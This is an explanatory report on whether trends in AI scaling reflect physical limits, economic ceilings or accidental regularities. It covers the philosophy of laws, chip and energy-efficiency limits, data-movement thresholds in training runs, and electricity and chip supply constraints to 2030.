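# Telling physical and economic ceilings from accidental regularities in AI scaling trends

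## What makes a trend a limit, a dependence or an accident

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by plotting several quantities: the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (its training compute), the electricity and money this takes, the efficiency of training methods, and the length of task that a model can complete. For years, many of these quantities have grown by a roughly constant factor each year, and forecasters extend the trends to estimate what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 or later. How much to trust such a forecast depends on why the growth has been steady. Physics or cost may end the growth at a level that engineers can calculate in advance. The trend may depend on another quantity and change when growth in that quantity changes. Or its steadiness may have come from luck or from the way someone chose to measure it.

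### Doubling times and logarithmic plots

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at y₀ and multiplies by g each year, then after t years it is y = y₀ × gᵗ. Taking logarithms gives log y = log y₀ + t × log g, which is a straight line in t with slope log g. An exponential therefore appears as a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. The doubling time is log 2 divided by log g, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

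*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation organisation METR, gives figures for a worked example. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. If the horizon doubles every 218 days, it grows about 3.2x a year. OpenAI's model o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. Eight doublings would raise that to about 166 hours, or a month of working time, and would take 4.8 years.

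An extrapolation like this can be wrong in its level or its slope. If every measured horizon is ten times too long, perhaps because the test tasks are tidier than real work, the whole line shifts down and every milestone, including the month-long task, arrives about two years (3.3 doublings) later. If the doubling time instead becomes twice as long from now on, the wait for the month-long task grows from 4.8 years to 9.6, and the delay is larger for each later milestone. Long-range forecasts therefore depend mostly on what sets the slope and what could change it.

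### Uranium and gold

Philosophers of science illustrate the difference between a limit and an accident with a standard pair of examples, which van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) traces to Hans Reichenbach and Carl Hempel. Presumably no solid sphere of enriched uranium or of gold is a mile wide. Critical mass rules out the uranium sphere because in a large enough lump each splitting atom triggers, on average, more than one further split, and the chain reaction destroys the lump long before it is a mile wide. Nothing comparable prevents a gold sphere of that size, but nobody has had that much gold in one place, and probably nobody ever will.

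The two statements have the same grammar and the same generality, so van Fraassen concludes that neither property can be what makes one of them a law. Similarly, two series of points can fit equally steep lines equally well, even though a physical limit will soon stop one trend and the other faces no such limit. Telling them apart therefore requires evidence from outside the plot.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* entry raises the possibility that there are no gold spheres more than 1,000 miles across because the universe contains too little gold. Scarcity would then explain their absence, so it would not be a coincidence. It would still not be a law, because the amount of gold is an initial condition that could have been different. A finite stock of training text would limit AI developers in the same way. Running out of text would stop a developer as surely as a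 law of nature would, so it makes sense for a forecaster to count both as physical limits.

### Would the pattern survive a change?

The uranium statement would have stayed true in many circumstances that would have made the gold statement false. If some empire had spent centuries collecting gold for a monument, there might have been a mile-wide gold sphere. The same effort with enriched uranium would have ended in disaster before it produced a sphere. Philosophers call this difference counterfactual support, meaning that a law lets us infer what would have happened in cases that never arose. As van Fraassen recounts, Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the coins in his pocket. All of them were silver, but it does not follow that a nickel would have been silver if he had put it there. It does follow from silver's melting point of 960.5°C that a silver coin would have melted if someone had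 heated it to that temperature.

The philosopher Marc Lange developed this idea into a theory of laws. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a logically closed set of truths is "stable" if all its members would remain true under any supposition consistent with the set. Lange identifies the laws with the truths that belong to such a set. The fact that everyone in a room is sitting does not belong to one, because it is consistent with someone shouting "Fire!", and people would get up if that happened.

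Lange (1999) thinks that laws do not simply survive more suppositions than accidents do. For example, all the wires on a table might happen to be copper. If copper had been an insulator, the wires would have been useless, but they would still have been copper. The accident survives this supposition, but the law that copper conducts electricity does not. Asking how robust a trend is, then, is too vague, and a forecaster has to name the change it might or might not survive. Growth in training compute, for instance, might survive the loss of a chip supplier but not a rise in interest rates.

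Van Fraassen doubts that counterfactuals can distinguish laws from accidental regularities, because everyday counterfactuals depend on unstated conditions. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true of a dry match and false of a wet one. This is a serious problem for a theory of laws, but it seems to me a smaller one for forecasting, where it mostly means that someone who predicts steady growth should write down what has to stay the same.

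### What a long streak is worth

Goodman also held that accidental generalisations gain no support from their instances, which matters for how much a forecaster should infer from a long straight trend line. Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show that whether a streak is informative depends on what else we believe about its source. In Fred Dretske's example, someone tosses a fair coin ten times and the first nine land heads. The probability of ten heads has risen from about one in a thousand to one half, but only because nine tosses are over. The chance of heads on the tenth has not changed. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example, there are a hundred men in a room, and the first fifty asked all turn out to be third sons. No law makes the men in that room third sons, but it would still be reasonable to become more confident that the next man is one.

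Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, recommends Lindy's law to someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend. Under this rule, a process is expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the current era of AI scaling began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026. The post puts the chance of its ending within two more years at 22%, which matches a rule that gives the trend a 7/(7 + x) chance of surviving another x years. This estimate depends on the starting year chosen, and the post treats the rule as a fallback. Understanding the process is better, just as an epidemiologist who knows the infection rate and the number of people still susceptible can do better than extend a curve.

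### Four kinds of regularity

A *physical ceiling* is a limit on a level or growth rate that follows from physical law or a finite stock, however much anyone is willing to pay. For example, no signal travels faster than light, so sending a result from one AI chip to another 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 3.3 milliseconds.

An *economic ceiling* comes from costs, financing or returns, and it moves when prices, revenue or willingness to pay change. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Higher revenue could postpone the slowdown, and a loss of investor confidence could bring it forward, because no physical law fixes the date.

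A *conditional regularity* is a trend with a real cause that holds only while a particular input keeps growing at its past rate. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the time horizon is one, with compute as the input. Karl Popper accused John Stuart Mill and others of overlooking this kind of dependence in history. As the blog Farnam Street summarises him, they treated trends as if they were unconditional laws. Drawing on Popper, Jordan (1963) adds in *Philosophy and Ideology* that we can never be certain we have found all the conditions a trend depends on. A forecaster who watches compute closely may therefore miss another input that stops growing at its past rate.

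An *accidental regularity* is a steady pattern with no single cause that would keep it steady. Changes in several causes may happen to offset one another. Training compute, for example, is roughly the money spent on computing multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. It would grow 4x in a year when spending grew 3.2x and operations per dollar grew 1.25x, and 4x again in a year when each doubled. Compute would follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, although neither factor grew steadily and nothing made one speed up as the other slowed.

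The *measurement artefact* is one kind of accident, a pattern that disappears when the metric, the sample or the scale changes. Scores on a test capped at 100% must flatten as models approach the cap, even if the models keep improving as fast as before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

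One quantity can fall under several of these headings at once, and a ceiling on a trend need not explain its slope. A cap on electricity supply might determine when compute must stop growing at 4x a year without explaining why it grew at 4x and not 3x. According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record climbed through three or four generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 km/h, where ramjets reached their technical limit and nobody had the will to develop a successor. Technology and economics together explain why the record stopped there, but the ramjet's limit doesn't explain how fast speeds rose in the age of propellers.

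### Date against input

Conditional regularities are hard to identify when everything grows steadily. Suppose an input grows 4x a year and an output grows 2x a year. The output might double every year regardless of the input, or it might be proportional to the square root of the input. Both rules fit the record perfectly until the input's growth slows. If it slows to 2x a year after year 3, the output would keep doubling under the first rule but grow about 1.4x a year under the second.

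| Year | Input | Output, if it follows the date | Output, if it is the square root of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 128 | 16 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 256 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 512 | 64 | 22.6 |

After the slowdown, the date rule still gives growth of 2x a year, and the square-root rule gives about 1.4x. Mixtures of the two rules fit the steady early years just as well. In a mixture, the output gains *a* doublings a year from the passage of time and *b* doublings for each doubling of the input. The input doubled twice a year in the early years, so any pair with a + 2b = 1 fits the data. With a = ½ and b = ¼, growth after the slowdown is about 1.7x. More data from those years would not narrow the range of predictions.

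Compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues add a model to get from this pattern to a causal claim. In the model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, and the compute that developers devote to experiments drives the improvement in algorithms. So if compute's exponential growth rate halves, the horizon's does too. This result depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If human researchers also drive algorithmic progress, and their numbers keep growing while compute growth slows, the same equations give a milder slowdown.

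### Four tests

The best evidence for a ceiling is a calculation from quantities measured independently of the trend. Physicists can calculate the critical mass of uranium from the behaviour of its nuclei, without surveying uranium spheres. Fitting an S-shaped curve to a trend and reading off its maximum is much weaker evidence, because the supposed limit then comes from the same trend whose future is in dispute. Even an independent calculation covers only the technology it describes, so the top speed of a ramjet need not be the limit for other kinds of aircraft.

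Varying an input while the date stays fixed can distinguish a dependence on that input from a dependence on the date. Whitfill and colleagues do something close to this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share their algorithms. Within each family, the horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, with some levelling off at the top. The researchers do not consider the result decisive. Because the algorithms stay the same, the comparison bears on whether compute lengthens horizons with existing methods, but not on whether slower compute growth would delay the discovery of new ones.

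When researchers suspect that a trend is an artefact, they need to measure it again with a different metric, sample of models or scale. A plateau that appears on one benchmark but vanishes on a harder one probably came from the first benchmark. Agreement between metrics is some evidence that the pattern is real, but weaker evidence if the metrics share a flaw. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of contamination, where test questions have leaked into training data, across widely used evaluation suites, and several contaminated tests could agree and all be wrong.

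The remaining test is to predict data that do not exist yet, including when and how the trend will break. Another year on the same line does little to separate the rival explanations, since most of them predicted it. Predicting that exponential growth must eventually end doesn't help either, because it gives no date. A slowdown in compute growth around 2028, if it happens, would be informative because growth in the time horizon should also slow if compute drives the trend, and continue if it does not. The effect would take time to appear in the data, since developers must first turn new computing capacity into better algorithms and finished models.

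## Physical limits on chips and on moving data between them

Around 2005 a physical limit ended Dennard scaling, one of the steadiest trends in computing. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues showed how to shrink transistors, the electronic switches in a chip, without making the chip run hotter. If engineers divide every length and the voltage by s, the transistor's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) also falls by a factor of s. The transistor can then switch s times as often. Its power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so power falls by a factor of s × s² ÷ s = s². Its area also falls by a factor of s², so a square millimetre of silicon holds s² times as many transistors, each s times faster, and draws the same power as before. *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007) describes how this became the industry's roadmap, with a new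 generation of chips about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and every two years later on.

Dennard scaling works only while the voltage keeps falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and at room temperature it takes at least 60 millivolts on the gate (the transistor's control terminal) to cut that current tenfold, at any transistor size. Each reduction in voltage therefore left less margin between on and off, and more current leaked. The insulating layer under the gate was also thinning towards a few atoms, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. The blog post *dennard scaling a necessary condition for moores law* (Shape of Code, 2026) puts the practical limits at about 1 volt for the voltage and 7 atoms for the insulating layer. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that leakage grew from about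 0.01% of switching power when chip features measured 1 micrometre to roughly 10% at 100 nanometres.

Clock speeds had stopped rising by 2007, but transistor counts kept growing. Intel's Pentium had nearly 5 million transistors in 1995, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip widely used for training AI models, has 80 billion and runs at only 1.83 GHz. Designers used the extra transistors to do more operations in parallel. Energy efficiency also kept improving, though more slowly. Operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that, so the gain per decade fell from a hundredfold to thirteenfold. Someone who foresaw the voltage limit in 2000 could therefore have predicted clock speeds correctly and still badly underestimated how much computing a chip would do.

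The same physics was also the basis for a wrong forecast in industry roadmaps of the early 2000s, that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. A 2014 study that Ho and colleagues cite found that leakage accounted for less than 2%. Chipmakers had changed the insulator in 2007, and in the 2010s they adopted FinFETs, a transistor design that leaks far less.

### Predicted ends of Moore's law

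Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued after Dennard scaling ended and despite many predictions that it would end too. Several of those predictions were about optical lithography, the printing of circuits with light, because the wavelength limits how fine the lines can be. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*, people declared the method finished in 1977 and again in 1986. Each wavelength does impose a limit, and resolution stalled in 2012 with 193-nanometre lasers. Chipmakers then switched to extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, using mirrors instead of lenses, and were mass-producing chips with it by 2019.

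Other predictions were based on the size of atoms. According to the software company Spiria's blog, Gordon Moore said in 1997 that density would reach atomic limits around 2017. In the H100, released in 2022, transistors are about 100 nanometres apart on average, roughly 200 times the repeating distance in a silicon crystal. Papers in 2002 and 2008 pointed to thermal noise and quantum effects. *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (2015), which cites both, predicted that chips would hit scaling limits in 30 to 40 years, so it is too early to check that forecast. Intel's Mark Bohr joked that the end "is always 10 years away", according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*.

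Moore said he could only ever see a couple of chip generations ahead before some kind of wall, but that the walls "keep receding". In the same interview, Physics World reports, he said he saw no way around the speed of light and the finite size of atoms. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reviews how engineers circumvented some earlier limits, and compares tight limits, which are close to what engineers can achieve, with loose ones, which are far beyond it. The lithography forecasters took a tight limit on one light source and applied it to chipmaking in general. The 60-millivolt rule constrained every conventional transistor at room temperature, so changing suppliers or spending more on the same design could not remove it.

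### How much efficiency is left

The best-known lower bound on the energy of computing comes from Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the lost distinction has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings. At 300 K, about room temperature, the bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which omits the ln 2, but the ranges in their calculation are far wider than this discrepancy.)

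Their paper starts from this bound to estimate how efficient CMOS, the standard technology of digital chips, could become. A bit held with so little energy would be unreliable, so they assume that each switch of a transistor takes between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. They also assume that one operation on 4-bit numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. Charging the wires between transistors takes additional energy, which depends on the length and capacitance of the wires and on the square of the voltage. They draw values at random from the range for each quantity and get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. After an adjustment for numerical precision, that is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

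The central estimate leaves room for a 207-fold gain in efficiency, but its standard deviation is a factor of about five, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, a 40-fold gain would take about 14 years, a 207-fold gain about 21, and a 1,000-fold gain about 27. Landauer's bound alone is much looser. If each operation took thirty switches at the theoretical minimum energy, a chip could perform about 10¹⁹ operations per joule, some 2,500 times the central estimate of the limit.

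Both figures assume that a transistor loses its stored energy as heat each time it switches. Reversible computing avoids erasing information and tries to recover that energy. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), known classical physics sets no minimum energy for such computations. Ho and colleagues exclude these designs because they would require substantially redesigning present chips.

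For now, a chip's electricity costs much less than the chip. In 2023 an H100 sold for $30,000, and running it at full power for five years would cost about $3,000 at American industrial electricity prices. But if chips became much cheaper to make and electricity did not, the limit on operations per joule would also limit how much computing a fixed budget could buy.

### Why larger clusters waste more time

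Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips, and moving data between them may become a problem long before the chips approach their efficiency limits. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how large a run could be if it had to finish in three months. In each step of training, the chips process a batch of tokens (word fragments), calculate how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its errors, and make the adjustment. The next step cannot begin until they have finished.

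Suppose a developer wants a model with ten times as many parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common guide to using compute efficiently, training takes about 20 tokens per parameter, so the new model needs ten times the text and 100 times the arithmetic. To finish in the same three months, the developer needs 100 times as many chips. If the batch size stays the same, each step takes only ten times the arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step. The run also has ten times as many steps, so each step must finish in a tenth of the time.

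Chips run small pieces of work inefficiently. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² memory reads and writes. Halving d divides the arithmetic by eight but the memory traffic only by four. On an H100 at 8-bit precision, the arithmetic units have to wait for data when the matrices are smaller than about 900 × 900.

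Chips must also exchange results. Developers can give each group of chips a different part of the batch, a different set of layers, or a different part of each matrix. In models with many "expert" subnetworks, they can also put different experts on different chips. Every method adds traffic between chips, but combining them keeps total traffic down. Falcon-180B's developers, for example, split its training across 4,096 chips, 64 ways by batch, 8 ways by layer and 8 ways within matrices.

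In the baseline simulation, H100s fall below 80% of the utilisation that a single chip can sustain once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The threshold for the older A100 is higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because Nvidia increased the H100's arithmetic speed by more than its memory and network bandwidth. A developer can exceed the threshold by paying for chips that are idle more of the time. If utilisation falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips, which is one of the cases in the paper, eight times as many chips do four times as much work. The threshold is therefore an economic ceiling in this report's terms, even though physical delays cause it.

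### Why the batch cannot simply grow

Larger batches would give each chip more work per step and reduce the number of steps. They help only up to a point, because a batch serves to estimate the direction in which to adjust the parameters. Once the estimate is fairly precise, more tokens improve it very little. Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the improvement from one step is

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise / b)

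where b is the batch size, ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch, and b_noise is the "critical batch size". A batch of exactly the critical size achieves half the maximum improvement. A batch ten times larger achieves 91%, so the developer pays for ten times the arithmetic in each step and gets 1.8 times the progress.

The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because its remaining errors are smaller and take more data to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this size grows with the sixth root of training compute. On that assumption, a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would have a batch of about 27 million tokens and roughly 0.8 seconds for each step.

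### The latency wall

At a much larger scale, adding chips stops helping. Layers have to run in order, and each matrix multiplication takes a minimum time to start and to pass on its results, even if the chips have almost nothing to calculate. Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil worked, derives the limit from this delay in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, its summary of the paper.

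With two multiplications per layer, once forwards through the model and once backwards, a step takes at least 4 × n × t, where n is the number of layers and t is the delay. A model with N parameters and 20N training tokens needs 20N/B steps at a batch size of B. If the whole run must finish in time T, then

N ≤ (T × B) / (80 × n × t)

For a three-month training run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, N is about 400 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 120N² in total, which puts the wall at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The paper's abstract rounds the two thresholds to 10²⁸ and 10³¹, and a broader 2024 report from Epoch AI places the wall between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³².

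Halving the delay or the number of layers raises the wall fourfold, as does doubling the batch or the duration, because compute depends on N². Light travels 2.7 kilometres in 9 microseconds, so most of the delay within a single building comes from chips and network equipment. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a delay of 4.5 microseconds on an A100 for even the smallest matrix multiplications. They think a tenfold reduction in total delay may be the most that anything like present technology allows, which would raise the wall by a factor of 100. Buying more chips can't get past the wall, so it fits the definition of a physical ceiling better than the first threshold does, but only for a given method of training.

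### How far away the thresholds are

When Epoch AI published its summary in 2024, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first threshold was 400 times larger, and the wall 400,000 times larger. At the paper's growth rate of 4.2x a year, training runs would reach them in about four and nine years, though the paper gives three and seven. Two more years of growth at that rate would, by extrapolation, have brought the largest run to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by late 2026, roughly a twentieth of the first threshold.

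The assumptions matter more than a year or two of growth. The table shows where H100s would fall below 80% of single-chip utilisation in a three-month run when one assumption changes.

| Change from the baseline | Threshold (FLOP) | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1x |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 5x |
| Fast links between all chips, not just groups of eight | 4 × 10²⁹ | 20x |
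| Shorter delays and fast links together | 5 × 10³¹ | 2,500x |
| Batch grows as (training tokens)^0.47 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 150x |
| Batch grows as (training compute)^0.33 | 3 × 10³³ | 150,000x |

In 2024, Nvidia already sold a system with fast links across larger groups of chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit for such systems near 10³⁰ FLOP, so the figure of 2 × 10²⁸ applies to only one kind of cluster. Their estimates are also uncertain because they inferred how model depth grows from the models in a single earlier study, which had not tested whether that growth was the best choice. If developers could make models wider without making them deeper, both thresholds would rise.

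The most optimistic assumption about batch size would raise the latency wall to as much as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, but a run that large would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Cost would become the limit much earlier, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

### Evidence since 2024

The row with the 0.47 exponent comes from experiments another group published days before Epoch AI's summary. Later work broadly supports this kind of growth in batch size. *Power Lines* (2025) also found that the critical batch size follows a power law in the number of training tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits an equation in which more tokens make larger batches useful and more parameters make little difference. Under the Chinchilla rule, larger models train on more tokens, so their batches can still grow. At 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the 0.47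 fit gives a batch of roughly 100 million tokens, about four times the baseline.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical size increases during training, which suggests that developers could start with small batches and enlarge them later. In a small experiment with 10.4 billion tokens, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found almost no loss of quality at batches of up to 2 million tokens, whereas the 0.47 fit predicts a critical size of about 0.9 million. The two studies may not define "critical" in the same way, but the result means that better training methods might allow larger batches.

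The exponent of 0.33 in the last row is harder to rely on. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size, which concerns the trade-off between steps and tokens, from the optimal batch size, which gives the best final model. It adds that the cost of experiments has severely limited research on the optimal size. A rule for one may not hold for the other, and using either here would mean extrapolating far beyond the scale of the experiments behind it.

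Another approach, DiLoCo, reduces how often chips need to communicate. Several groups of chips each train their own copy of a model and combine the results only occasionally. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) tested DiLoCo on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The method cut total communication by a factor of more than 100, and the models came out slightly better than with ordinary training, as the paper's scaling laws had predicted. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) develops the method for training runs that must cope with failures, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model leaves out.

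This is good evidence that traffic between copies need not be the bottleneck. It is less relevant to the latency wall, because the layers within each copy still run one after another. The tests were also small. Under the Chinchilla rule, training a 10-billion-parameter model takes about 10²² FLOP, less than a millionth of the first threshold.

### A bound and a slope

The doubling time for energy efficiency rose from 1.5 years before 2000 to 2.7 years afterward, while Landauer's bound stayed the same. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* calculated that one Intel processor's efficiency would reach the bound in under 18 years if it doubled every 1.57 years. At the slower rate, it would take about 31 years. The bound determines how much efficiency can improve, but the date of reaching it also depends on the growth rate, which has other causes. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calls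 Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and warns that designers may never reach the limits he derives.

A forecaster can use the data-movement thresholds in the same way. Starting from 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, training compute would reach a threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a little over two years if it grows 4.2x a year, and in about four and a half years if it grows 2x a year. The growth rate depends on how quickly developers can obtain chips and electricity and how much they are willing to spend, not on the physics of moving data.

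## Electricity and chip supply

Most limits that electricity and chip supply place on AI training behave like economic ceilings, because they rise when buyers pay more. Forecasters often treat them as physical limits, since power stations and chip factories take years to build. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be possible by 2030. The researchers considered electricity, chips, training data and communication delays separately. They projected the supply of the first three, estimated the share of the electricity and chips that one developer could get, and calculated the largest run that each constraint would allow in two to nine months. The binding constraint is the one that allows the smallest run.

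| Input | Projected for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | Present networks, larger batches | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

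Combining the four constraints, the researchers concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity the tightest constraint and chips the next. The existing trend of 4x growth a year, continued for six years from the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of 2024, gives the same figure. The ranges are wide. The electricity range for training across several sites corresponds to growth of 2.7x to 5.8x a year, so the trend could continue, but a large slowdown is also possible.

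### From FLOP to gigawatts

The power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP can be estimated from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip, with its share of networking and cooling, needs up to 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed up to 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times the Llama cluster's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). American power stations produced 477 GW on average in 2023.

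Later forecasts gave similar figures. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates the 2.1x annual growth in power for frontier training to about 10 GW. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, forecast 4 to 16 GW for the largest training run of 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates the growth of individual machines to a supercomputer with two million chips that would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion.

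The agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they extend overlapping trends in compute, efficiency and cluster size. They estimate how much power developers would want if those trends continued. The forecast produced with EPRI does not model in detail the bottlenecks to supplying that power, and its summary says the upper end of the forecast may not be feasible.

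The 2024 report estimated supply by starting from about 40 GW of American data-centre capacity and assuming growth of 15% a year, in line with several outside forecasts, which gives 90 GW in 2030. Websites, cloud computing and other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, it could use 8 GW.

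Because AI gets only the power that other uses leave, small changes in the growth rate greatly affect how much it gets. By the same arithmetic, 10% growth would leave the largest run about 3 GW, and 20% would leave it about 15 GW. The estimate also uses a deliberately conservative assumption that supply won't exceed what utilities and analysts were forecasting. It therefore depends on plans utilities had made by 2024, which they can change when customers want more power.

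Supply seems to have grown faster than the estimate assumed. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States. If electricity is divided in the same way, the country had over 20 GW for AI at the end of 2025, and the 2024 projection put it at 30 GW five years later. Some of the difference may come from how the estimates count capacity, because the forecast with EPRI put the American total at 5 GW in 2025.

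### What power costs beside the chips

A gas power station costs about $900 per kilowatt of capacity to build, or $2,500 with carbon capture. Epoch AI estimated that a developer that had to build its own gas plants would spend $1,500 to $4,000 per H100 on construction and about $2,000 on running them, which adds at most 20% to the chip's $30,000 price. The researchers expected the added cost to reach 40% of the chip's price by 2030, because computing power per dollar was improving faster than computing power per watt.

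Even if electricity cost 40% as much as the chips, doubling its cost would make little difference to a fast exponential trend. A developer would pay $1.80 in total for every dollar of chips instead of $1.40, so a fixed budget would buy 22% fewer chips. If the developer's compute had been growing 4x a year, this would set it back about two months. Similarly, building gas plants at these prices for the 9 GW machine in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* would cost between $8 billion and $23 billion, compared with $200 billion for the machine.

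Waiting for cheap power costs more than buying expensive power. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a $30,000 chip loses almost $9,000 of its value during a year in a warehouse, while the most expensive gas option would have added $6,000. A developer whose chips would otherwise sit idle should be willing to pay well above the normal price for on-site generators.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that a shortage of grid connections led some AI companies to generate power on site, usually from natural gas. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140 MW data centre into service in 122 days this way. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, in reply to the popular argument that China will win the AI race because it builds power stations faster.

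### Delays that money does little to shorten

The case that power does limit AI scaling is mainly about delays. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that energy is holding up AI construction because electricity cannot reach the data centres, even though America has enough of it. A developer can build a large data centre in under two years. In Epoch AI's 2024 figures, a gas or solar plant also takes less than two years, and a transformer can take up to two years to arrive. But a new power station waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and a transmission line took about ten years to complete. If a developer plans to quadruple its capacity in a year and a missing connection delays all the new capacity by a year, it will have a quarter of the planned capacity on the planned date.

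On-site gas plants avoid the grid, but the examples so far are small. Supplying a 10 GW training run would take about 70 projects the size of xAI's, which is 140 MW. Developers would compete for turbines, and the chief executive of NextEra, America's largest utility, has said that pipeline construction could be an obstacle. The United States has built gas plants quickly before, adding 250 GW between 2000 and 2010, but Epoch AI thought that expanding beyond about 100 GW for data centres would take an unprecedented effort.

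Getting permission for power projects is a separate problem. xAI's turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, rose sharply nearby. When Amazon tried to buy 960 MW directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit the purchase to 300 MW, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition among the constraints tightening in the United States. Anthropic, a developer that would benefit from faster approvals, describes "yearslong delays" for data centres, power stations and transmission lines.

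A refused permit is hard to classify as either a physical or an economic ceiling. Paying more may not overturn the refusal, but a government could reverse it even if technology and electricity prices stayed the same. Forecasting this kind of limit requires a judgment about politics, which can't be derived from estimates of generating capacity.

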